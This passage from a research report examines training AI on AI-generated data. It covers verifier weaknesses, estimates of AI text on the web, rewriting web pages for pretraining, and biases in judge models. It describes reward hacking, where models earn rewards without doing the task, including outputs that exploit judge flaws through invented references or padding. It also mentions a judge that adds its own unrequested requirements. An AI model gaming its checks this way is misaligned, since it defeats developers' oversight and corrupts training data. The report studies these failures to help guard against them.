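At p = 50% it almost never happens, but at 1% or 99% it happens 85% of the time. Progress on a fixed set of questions therefore slows as the model masters some and keeps failing the rest. Some problems may yield no right answers at all. Iyengar examined 175 AI systems that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 real software issues, and found 26 issues that none of them had resolved.

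Progress is also slow if the check is loose compared with the random variation in the answers, as Sheen and Zhou proved for linear regression.

A check that a model can exploit may force the developer to stop training early. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge answers to reasoning problems because it had seen *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing the task well. It used such judges for general requests, where no simple program could check the answer. It added them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. By contrast, R1-Zero had trained for 10,400 steps with program checks.

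Repeated rounds can also reduce the variety of solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method on 30% of attempts and by a rare method on 1%. A perfect check removes the wrong answers and leaves the ratio between the methods at 30 to 1. However, a sample of 16 attempts has an 85% chance of missing the rare method.

The mathematics is the same as for rare words. If each round keeps ten solutions to a problem and the next model copies the proportions of methods among them, the chance that two solutions use different methods falls by a tenth per round on average. After ten rounds, it is about 35% of its original value. This probably overstates the loss in real models, which can relearn a method from other problems.

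DeepSeek's training also penalised R1-Zero for moving too far from a reference model. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the change without limiting its total size. Voting still helped at the end, which shows that the model's answers still varied, but not how many methods the model still used.

### Tests that cover too little

Program checks can also accept wrong answers. One task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also cut off everything after the decimal point, so it would return 2 instead of 2.5. The function passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

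In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this problem by taking programs that had passed the original tests and running them on much larger sets of tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, and on 128 of 321 tasks from the similar MBPP collection, fewer than 90% of these programs were correct.

Some developers have a model try again until an answer passes. With a leaky test, this makes false passes more common. Stroebl and colleagues summarised the results of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval in a simple model. It treats 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a right answer per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table applies these numbers to 100 tasks, and its last column gives the share of false passes among programs accepted on the final attempt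 allowed:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a right program accepted | Tasks with a wrong program accepted | False share of all passes | False share on the final attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 11 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 64 | 17 | 21% | 42% |
| 3 | 67 | 21 | 24% | 58% |
| 5 | 70 | 25 | 27% | 62% |
| 10 | 71 | 28 | 28% | 63% |
| No limit | 72 | 28 | 28% | – |

A wrong program is equally likely to pass the check on any attempt. But the share of passing programs that are wrong rises with later attempts, because most easy tasks get a passing program on the first attempt, leaving mainly hard ones.

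Iyengar gives a general formula for a single task. If an attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability a, and an accepted answer of any kind with probability s, then the chance of ending up with a right answer after N attempts is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

This can't exceed a/s, however large N becomes. For the hard tasks in the example, a is 0.13 and s is about 0.35, so the limit is 37%.

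The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a false pass does. In the example, if a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, the developer should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does six times as much, the developer is better off not using the model.

The effect on a training set depends on which passing answers the developer keeps. If the developer takes the same number of answers to every task and keeps all that pass, about 16% of the kept programs are wrong, however many answers the model writes. But most of the kept programs are for easy tasks. Keeping one program per task represents the hard tasks better, but the share of wrong programs rises towards 28%. The model's error rate on the hard tasks is 0.87, above the breakdown point of 0.8 that the formula of Feng and colleagues gives for this test. Real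 training may tolerate more errors than the formula implies, because wrong programs can differ from one another.

Wrong programs that pass the tests are often concentrated in a few tasks. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and found that no wrong programs passed the public tests on most problems, but many passed on some. A developer could therefore catch many more wrong programs by finding and strengthening the worst tests.

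The two studies measure different things, though they seem to disagree about which models benefit most from weak tests. Stroebl and colleagues measured how often passing programs were wrong and found that the rate was higher for weaker models. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs passed and found that the rate was higher for stronger models, ranging on HumanEval from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar nevertheless presents this as a replication of the earlier result.

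Both findings can be true, because the strong model's mistakes are harder to catch but much rarer. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and their wrong programs pass at Iyengar's two rates. Then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A check that compares only final answers would accept this solution, and a model trained on it could learn to cross out digits.

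How often this happens depends partly on how easy the answers are to guess. Suppose a model properly solves 10% of problems and guesses at random on the rest. On questions with four options, it guesses correctly on another 22.5%, so 69% of the solutions that pass contain worthless reasoning. If the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, as on AIME, guesses make up less than 1% of the solutions that pass. Educated guesses and solutions in which two mistakes cancel out would pass more often than random guesses.

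DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct results and for a simple format, but not for good reasoning. The model's reasoning was often hard to read, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When the company trained R1, it added a reward for using the right language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. A program can thus check some qualities besides correctness, but each needs its own check.

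### Proof checkers

A proof checker examines every step of a proof. In Lean, the best-known example, a person or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and the results already proved. Wrong proofs can't pass, so a and s in Iyengar's formula are equal and the limit is 100%. More attempts can then only help, as long as the model has some chance of finding a proof.

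In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about the difficulty of calculating two quantities from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the table. The proofs establish that the permanent needs more than a polynomial number of these operations.

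Both proofs came with Lean versions. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's has roughly 73,000 lines. Aaronson writes that the Lean code certifies the proofs to a standard well above what journals normally require.

Models can also produce checked proofs in large numbers. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of AI agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. Even the 800 unused theorems could serve as training examples, because each has a valid proof.

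The kernel is also a program and can contain mistakes. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a kernel bug. A malicious program could use the bug to prove any statement, true or false (Lean, 2026). The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report (*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). A second, independently written checker reduces this risk, although Kumar showed that one file could exploit separate bugs in both.

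### Whether the theorem is the intended one

A more common problem is that the Lean code may state a different theorem from the one its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false in Lean. This version states that if n is at least 3, then no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

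This mistake would be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. An accidental change that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous. For example, if the code required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition. The theorem would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

Someone who understands the mathematics therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which can be a lot of work. Xena reports that one Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

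Xena also looked at 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, and some of the code proved intermediate results instead.

A Lean proof of the wrong theorem is still valid, so it remains a good example for a model learning to write Lean proofs, but it is a bad one for a model learning to translate mathematics from English into Lean. If a developer had paired the main theorem of each of those 290 papers with the theorem in its code, at least 13% of the pairs would have been wrong, even if every proof had passed the checker.

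A written proof can differ from its Lean version even when both are of the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A model that translates a proof into Lean can replace a faulty step with one that works. The Lean version then proves the theorem, but a developer who trains a model on the written version may still teach it the faulty step.

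A mismatch doesn't always mean the written proof is wrong. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the Lean proof with the papers it was based on. The final theorem was the intended one, but some intermediate results were narrower than those in the papers or used different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated revealed a mathematical error in either version.

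## Web text written or rewritten by AI

No program can check most of what people publish online, such as a product review or a page about a town's history. Yet the web is the largest source of pretraining text, and AI has now written or edited about a quarter of web pages. This AI-written or AI-edited text can end up in a new model's training data whether or not the developer wants it.

### How much of the web comes from AI

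Most estimates rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that saves copies of billions of public web pages about once a month. AI developers also use these copies, called crawls, as training data.

The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used Open Pangram to check 490,000 English pages from 49 crawls for AI writing. Open Pangram is a free detector, a language model trained to recognise AI writing by its word choice and sentence structure. Many pages in any crawl are older than ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, so the researchers also looked separately at pages dated after that. They note that only 10% to 15% of pages had a date in their code, and that these pages were not a random selection.

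In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages and corrected the results for the mistakes of AI-text detectors. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covered only new English websites. The researchers took the earliest copy of each page from the Internet Archive and tested its longest paragraph with a commercial version of Pangram. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) counted whole English websites on which AI had written most of the text.

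| Study | What it counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English | August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | First half of 2025 | 35% |
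| He and Govindan | English websites written mostly by AI | January to July 2026 | 21% |

The AI share of new pages is higher than the AI share of all pages because human writing from earlier years is still online. The share of new pages can also stop rising while the share of all pages continues to grow. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by the company Graphite in which the AI share of new English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) reports that, by Graphite's count, AI now writes as many online articles as people do. If half of all new pages came from AI, the share of all pages would keep rising towards half. Visokay and colleagues estimate that this share rose by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two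 years.

AI text appears on 29.5% of .com pages but about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The share is 11.6% among the websites that other important sites link to most and 27.5% among the least connected, which include small-business and personal sites.

### How detector errors change the estimate

Suppose that a share θ of pages contains AI text. A detector catches a share s of those pages and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones. It then flags a total share of

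q = θs + (1 − θ)f,

so the true share is

θ = (q − f) / (s − f).

Visokay and colleagues estimated f, the share of human-written pages wrongly flagged as AI, from pages saved before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the old pages written only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. To check that these were mistakes, they ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged only two. They estimated s, the share of AI texts correctly flagged, from collections of texts with known authors. On RAID, a large English collection, Open Pangram flagged 72% of the AI texts.

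Their full calculation lets these rates vary with language, length and type of website. For English pages, it also uses a second detector, Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. On old human pages, the two detectors' mistakes were almost independent. Both flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. On AI texts, however, they tended to miss the same ones. The calculation assumes independence there too, which makes the estimate somewhat too low. Much of the AI text in the test collections also came from models of around 2023, so the estimate will be even further below the true figure if newer models are harder to detect.

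The formula helps explain why the two figures for English pages in the summer of 2026, 10% and 33%, differ so much. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct their figure. With their false-alarm rate of about 1% and catch rate of 72%, a flagged share of 10% implies a true share of about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also excluded the 42% of saved pages that had too little text. If the detector almost never flags such pages, excluding them would raise the 13% to about 22%. The remaining gap may come from differences in how the two teams extracted the text and in the threshold they used for flagging a page.

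### What developers filter out

Developers already discard most web text before training. For its public dataset FineWeb, the AI company Hugging Face began with 96 web crawls, which basic filtering reduced to about 36 trillion tokens. Much of this text was repeated, which Hugging Face attributes to the many websites that copy one another or reuse the same template. Hugging Face then removed near-duplicates and applied further rules, such as rejecting pages on which few lines end in punctuation, which left 15 trillion tokens.

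A quality classifier is a small model that scores each page. To build one, Hugging Face's *FineWeb* used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate about 500,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model learned to imitate these ratings and then scored the whole dataset. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 removed 92% of the text, and models trained on the remaining text did better on tests. Models trained with a stricter cutoff did better on tests of knowledge but considerably worse on two tests of everyday common sense.

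None of these filters is designed to detect who wrote a page. Deduplication would remove most copies of an AI-written paragraph that a website published a thousand times, but it would keep a thousand different AI-written articles. A quality classifier would probably reject AI-written advertising and keep a clear AI-written lesson on fractions. It may even favour AI writing. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) used several classifiers, including one from a project called DCLM. The examples of good text used to train that classifier came partly from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly AI-written answers.

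He and Govindan found that a lot of AI text can pass rules meant to filter out low-quality pages. Before looking for AI writing, they applied the quality rules from Dolma, a dataset for training language models, and discarded pages that mostly repeated other pages on the same site. AI had still written most of the text on 21% of the remaining websites. Among pages long enough to test, 85% of those saved since 2020 passed the Dolma rules, compared with 79% of those saved in 2014, though changes in web design could explain this difference.

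### Using a detector as a filter

A developer who wants to remove AI text itself could discard every page that a detector flags. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 pages, using the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured. Pangram 4's calculated catch rate on RAID is about 87%. The middle column assumes that Open Pangram errs as often on government pages as on other English pages.

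| | Open Pangram, English pages | Open Pangram, .gov pages | Pangram 4, English pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pages at the start | 328 | 58 | 328 |
| Human pages at the start | 672 | 942 | 672 |
| AI pages removed | 236 | 42 | 285 |
| Human pages removed | 30 | 42 | fewer than 1 |
| AI pages left | 92 | 16 | 43 |
| AI share of the pages left | 12.5% | 1.8% | 6% |

Filtering with Open Pangram removes 4.5% of the human pages and cuts the AI share from 33% to 12.5%. On government pages, half of the pages it flags are human-written, because far more of the pages there are human-written to begin with. The filter therefore helps most on the parts of the web that contain the most AI text.

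Open Pangram works much worse in languages other than English. It caught only 36% of the AI texts in a multilingual test. Used as a filter, it would also throw away more than a quarter of the human writing on pages that combine English with another language.

These mistakes are also systematic. Visokay and colleagues found that false alarms clustered on particular websites, probably because the detector reacted to a site's template. The method of He and Govindan wrongly flagged a website that hosts the Bible. Detectors like Binoculars flag text that a language model can easily predict, and models can easily predict the Bible because it appears many times in their training data. A filter with such errors would remove certain kinds of human text almost completely, even if its average error rate was low.

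Judging a website by several pages instead of one reduces random errors. When He and Govindan classified a site from a single page, they missed up to about 15% of AI sites and wrongly flagged 0.7% of human ones. With 15 pages per site, these rates fell to 1.5% and 0.12%. More pages don't help when the detector misjudges them all in the same way, as it does on the Bible site. Only a third of the websites had 15 suitable pages. The method also used a free detector that misses text from the newest models. A commercial detector could catch it, but would cost more than 300 times as much.

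### Whether AI text is bad text

Removing AI text makes sense only if it is worse for training than the human text a developer would otherwise use. Dolezal and colleagues compared 33 monthly samples of new websites. They found no significant increase in false statements in months with more AI text, but with so few months, they could have missed a small increase.

They did find less variety in meaning. AI websites were 33% more similar to one another than human websites were, on a numerical measure of how similar two texts are. They were also about twice as positive in tone. If AI text gradually replaces human text in training data, losing unusual material may therefore be a bigger danger than an increase in false statements. Quality filters assess one page at a time, so they can't measure how similar the pages they keep are to one another.

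People who inspect websites find more rubbish than before. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes collections of web text in South Slavic languages. Reviewers who checked the most common websites removed 1% of the texts collected in 2021 and 2022. They removed 15 times that share from the 2024 collection, and the paper names text generators as the likely cause. The reviewers could remove this AI text because it was bad, without having to prove who wrote it.

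Most of the web estimates also count pages that a person wrote and AI edited. If a local historian uses a chatbot to correct the grammar of an article based on parish records, a detector may flag the page even though its facts appear nowhere else. A filter that removes low-quality text would keep the page. But it would also keep fluent articles in which many models repeat the same false date, and a model trained on those articles would learn the error.

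### Training on newer crawls

In 2024, Hugging Face looked for harm more directly by training models on different web crawls and comparing them. It trained 192 models, two for each crawl, with 1.8 billion parameters and 27 billion tokens each. The models trained on the latest crawls were among the better ones, even though phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", had become much more common. The researchers concluded that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help. They also found large, unexplained differences between older crawls, so something other than AI text may have made the latest ones better.

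The web has changed a great deal since early 2024, when Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appeared on only about 7% of .com pages. In the formula for strong model collapse, the lasting error grows with the square of the synthetic share, so going from 7% to 24% would multiply it by about 12. A harmless result in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about today's crawls. Hugging Face also warned that the result might not hold for much larger training runs.

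### Rewriting poor pages

A developer can have a model rewrite a poor page instead of discarding it. For instance, the model might turn a rambling forum post about waterproofing a tent into a numbered tutorial. This kind of repair appeals to developers who are running short of text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, point out that strict quality filters remove 90% of the data, which leaves too little for a training run of 15 trillion tokens. They combined several classifiers to keep more pages, and added rewritten text.

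Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested what rewriting can save. They took FineWeb pages with an educational score of 0 or 1 as poor and those with a 4 or 5 as good. A small model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, rewrote pages as tutorials. The researchers then trained new models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests:

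| First half of the training text | Second half | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor pages | Poor pages | 8.83 |
| Poor pages, rewritten | Poor pages | 9.63 |
| Good pages | Good pages | 11.82 |
| Poor pages, rewritten | Good pages | 12.99 |
| Good pages, rewritten | Good pages | 14.30 |

Replacing half of the good pages with rewritten poor ones raised the score by 1.17 points. Repeating a run with a different random starting point typically changed the score by less than half a point, so the gain is probably real. But rewritten good pages helped more than rewritten poor ones, and the rewritten poor pages hardly helped at all without any good pages.

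Some of the gain may come from the form of the text. Many of the tests consist of questions about a passage, and rewritten text often has questions and answers or clear steps. When the researchers had a model turn pages into tables, each with a question and an answer, the score on one reading test was 18.7 points higher than with DCLM, the best ordinary web dataset they tested. But the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 9.25 to 7.66. The strict educational filter had weakened the same skill. Models seem to learn something about everyday situations from ordinary web text that tidy educational text leaves out.

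Filtering AI-rewritten text by format alone can select the worse training data. Niklaus and colleagues asked two models of the same size to turn web pages into mathematics problems with solutions. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, Qwen 3 included both parts every time, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. Yet across four kinds of rewriting, models trained on SmolLM2's text scored 16.55 on average, compared with 14.49 for Qwen 3's. In a larger sample of 10,000 Qwen 3 outputs, 7,619 began with the word "Problem". The researchers attribute the lower score to this lack of variety, although SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting.

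### How much rewritten text to use

Kang and colleagues got their best results with about 30% rewritten text. Niklaus and colleagues tried shares from 10% to 90% and found that 60% to 80% worked best, though every share they tried beat DCLM.

Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, which favours training on ordinary text. Niklaus and colleagues tested models with questions, which favours training on text that contains questions and answers. The best share of rewritten text therefore depends on what the model is for. Niklaus and colleagues confirmed that mixtures do better than rewritten text alone. For tutorials, the score was 14.30 with an equal mixture of web and rewritten text, and 12.32 without any web text. For mathematics problems, the difference was only 0.11 points.

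DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) tested a fixed share of 40% synthetic text, with ordinary web text making up the rest. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result. These are the average accuracies of models with 3 billion parameters on 14 tests:

| Synthetic 40% of the training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (all ordinary web text) | 53.5% |
| Ordinary web text, rewritten as questions and answers | 55.3% |
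| Cosmopedia: textbooks, blog posts and stories written from prompts | 55.8% |
| Selected good pages, rewritten for Nemotron-CC | 58.8% |
| Selected good pages, rewritten with DatologyAI's method | 60.8% |

Rewriting ordinary pages gained 1.8 points, while the datasets that started from selected pages gained 5.3 and 7.3. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing better pages from the effect of rewriting them better. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on DatologyAI's data needed 7.7 times less training to match the final accuracy of one trained on ordinary web text. The company also reports that the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have described using rewritten text or benefiting from it.

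### Why the source text matters

A model that rewrites a page takes its topic and facts from that page, whereas a model that writes a textbook chapter from a few keywords can draw only on what it learned in training, including any mistakes. The chapter is also likely to cover what was most typical of the topic in that training and leave out rare cases.

The experiments mostly favour rewriting web pages over generating new text, but the margin varies. In the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, models trained on Cosmopedia scored 10.33, compared with 11.82 for good web pages and 13.54 for rewritten web pages from Nemotron-CC. But in DatologyAI's tests, Cosmopedia did slightly better than rewritten ordinary pages, even though filling its 40% share took more than two passes through the dataset. Cosmopedia also relies on web text, since its prompts were derived from web pages.

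When Gemma 3 models turned pages into mathematics problems, the 27-billion-parameter model did no better than the 1-billion-parameter model. *BeyondWeb* reports that simple summaries of web pages worked about as well as Cosmopedia. Both results suggest that the rewriter helps mainly by presenting the page's information more clearly and concisely, rather than by adding its own knowledge, which would make the source matter less.

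A verifier can also check rewritten text against its source. A program can compare every number in a tutorial with the original page and reject the tutorial if they differ, which is impossible for a chapter written from keywords. This catches only the rewriter's mistakes. If the forum post recommends the wrong glue, a faithful tutorial will too, and a quality classifier would probably rate the tutorial higher than the post because its prose is clearer.

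### A different test from the collapse experiments

Kang and colleagues argue that their results contradict some predictions about model collapse. They fitted curves to estimate the lowest error possible with unlimited model size and data. This minimum was lower for every mixture of web and synthetic text than for unfiltered web text alone, whereas theories of collapse had predicted that adding synthetic data would raise it. The estimates are extrapolated from models with at most 3 billion parameters. The researchers consider the higher error from AI-written textbooks consistent with the theories.

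Shumailov and colleagues ran their experiment for nine generations and mostly cut off outside information. Kang and colleagues tested something different. They trained for one round on synthetic text made from fresh web pages, and mixed in more web pages.

The results for rewriting are also averages, so they are weak evidence about rare facts. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than web text. A rewriter can also drop details, as the writer model did in Singh and Pawar's financial chain. Developers can limit such losses by keeping the original pages.

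The source text increasingly contains AI writing, so rewriting it is becoming a second round of synthetic data. Niklaus and colleagues tested this by rewriting Cosmopedia, which the model Mixtral had written, as tutorials and mixing it with good web pages. A model trained on this mix scored 13.88, between the 12.99 for rewritten poor pages and the 14.30 for rewritten good ones. A second model's rewriting therefore did not ruin the text, at least when half of the training data still came from good web pages. A more realistic test of the web's future would repeat the process for many rounds, feed each model's pages into the next crawl, and measure knowledge of rare facts as well as average scores.

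## Where filters fail

Programs can't check most text, so developers often have another model judge it. For example, Hugging Face's quality classifier for web pages was trained on a language model's ratings. These judges have their own biases, and even a good one misses some problems in a dataset.

### Judges that favour their own answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen on 620 questions American doctors had asked about patient care. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers to each one, presented in random order and without names.

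A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the whole panel also ranked its answers first on average. The researchers therefore held the answer fixed and changed only the judge:

self-preference = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the answer's own model).

All eight models showed a bias toward their own answers, averaging 1.22 places and ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two Qwen models ranked their own answers above only 30% and 19% of the others, so a simple count of wins would have missed their bias.

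Removing the grading criteria barely changed the bias, and showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The judges were therefore probably reacting to the answers themselves. One possible reason is style. Another is that a model that has learned a wrong dose will write it in its answer and later rank that answer highly. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the model's own ranking may prove more accurate in some cases. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes measuring self-preference against trusted reference judgements for this reason.

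Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the comparison by having models judge selections instead of written answers. Without labels, the self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whoever had made it. Model names had no such effect on the medical judges, perhaps because a model doesn't always connect a product name with itself. A developer can easily remove labels, but can't remove the style and beliefs in an answer without rewriting it.

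A judge may also favor output from other models in its own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied models that judge text about images. Among models based on Qwen, the judge favored the other model's output in nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with a different model.

### Mistakes that generator and judge share

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six small open models questions about medical images and then had each model check its own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

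The researchers next had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written each one. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had written the answer itself. For example, a model that accepts 60% of another model's wrong answers would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

When a judge solved the problem again without seeing the first answer, its new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. Errors also persisted when the models used their own verdicts as feedback. After five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the judge's approval. The models had corrected at most 5.9%.

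In Jin and colleagues' remedy, a model that gives a different answer the second time writes a question about the visible detail that separates the two answers, such as which lung contains a shadow. A fresh model call, which isn't shown either answer, looks for that detail, and its observation decides whether the original answer stands. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the answer. In a preliminary version, the check withdrew approval from 2,809 wrong answers and 1,064 right ones. By the researchers' percentages, that raised accuracy among approved answers only from about 43% to 46%.

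A different judge is often a simpler remedy. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine sets of problems, using a measure they call *verifier gain*:

gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right).

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the judge came from another model family. More accurate models gained no more from checking themselves than weaker ones did. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models already check their work while they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

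Judges from different companies can also complement one another. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of long research reports and programming work. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the programming. This is more encouraging than the results on multiple-choice questions, where accurate models often choose the same wrong answer.

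There is weaker evidence that adding a review by another company's model catches more errors than having the first model review the work again. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs that a Claude model had written. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The origin of some of the Claude review records was also uncertain.

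### Why the highest scores can mislead

A judge's score reflects both the quality of an output and the judge's error, so a filter that keeps the highest-scoring outputs selects for overrated outputs as well as good ones. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of a top output's lead over the mean score comes from error. Stricter selection still improves quality in this case, but only half as fast as it raises scores.

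Selection does more harm if a few outputs have very large errors. Suppose that one output in 1,000 contains a trick, such as a confident list of invented references, that earns it the top score although its quality is only average. The judge scores everything else perfectly. The table gives quality in standard deviations above the average output:

| Share of outputs kept | Share of kept outputs with the trick | Average quality of kept outputs |
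|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.68 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

The judge is wrong about only 0.1% of all outputs, so a random sample of its verdicts would look nearly perfect. A person who read twenty outputs from the top 0.2% would almost certainly find the trick.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2022. They used one large scoring model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and selected outputs with the smaller ones. As selection became stronger, the smaller model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. When they took the best of several outputs, the large model's score followed the formula

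d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the outputs away from what the generator usually writes. The constant α describes the initial benefit and β the damage from the scoring model's flaws. The best point is d = α/(2β), so halving β allows selection to go twice as far before quality starts to fall. Larger scoring models, and ones trained on more data, reached a higher peak.

One flaw that selection could exploit today is a judge's preference for longer answers. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. Longer answers may have been more thorough, but the researchers also describe an experiment by others in which long answers scored highly even when paired with unrelated questions. A filter that kept only the answers such a judge ranked highest would favour padding.

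In a training loop, outputs that use the trick become more common, as happened with the verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python". *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues that an imperfect verifier's flaws limit how far a system can improve by learning from its own successes. It recommends using evidence from outside the system, such as whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. The argument is theoretical, and Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, which runs large online marketplaces where such evidence is plentiful. Where there is no such evidence, a developer can have a second judge score the selected outputs without using it to select them, and stop making the filter stricter when that judge's scores begin to fall.

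### Rare outputs that a filter discards

Judges can also reject good outputs, especially unusual ones. Suppose 950 of 1,000 correct solutions use a common method and 50 use a rare one, and a judge rejects 5% of the common solutions and 60% of the rare ones. The judge wrongly rejects less than 8% of the solutions overall, but the rare method's share falls from 5% to 2.2%. If each new model copies the proportions in its training data and the same judge filters its outputs, the share falls to about 0.4% after the third round of filtering.

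Some judges reject unfamiliar work because they add their own requirements. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in programming tasks as required.

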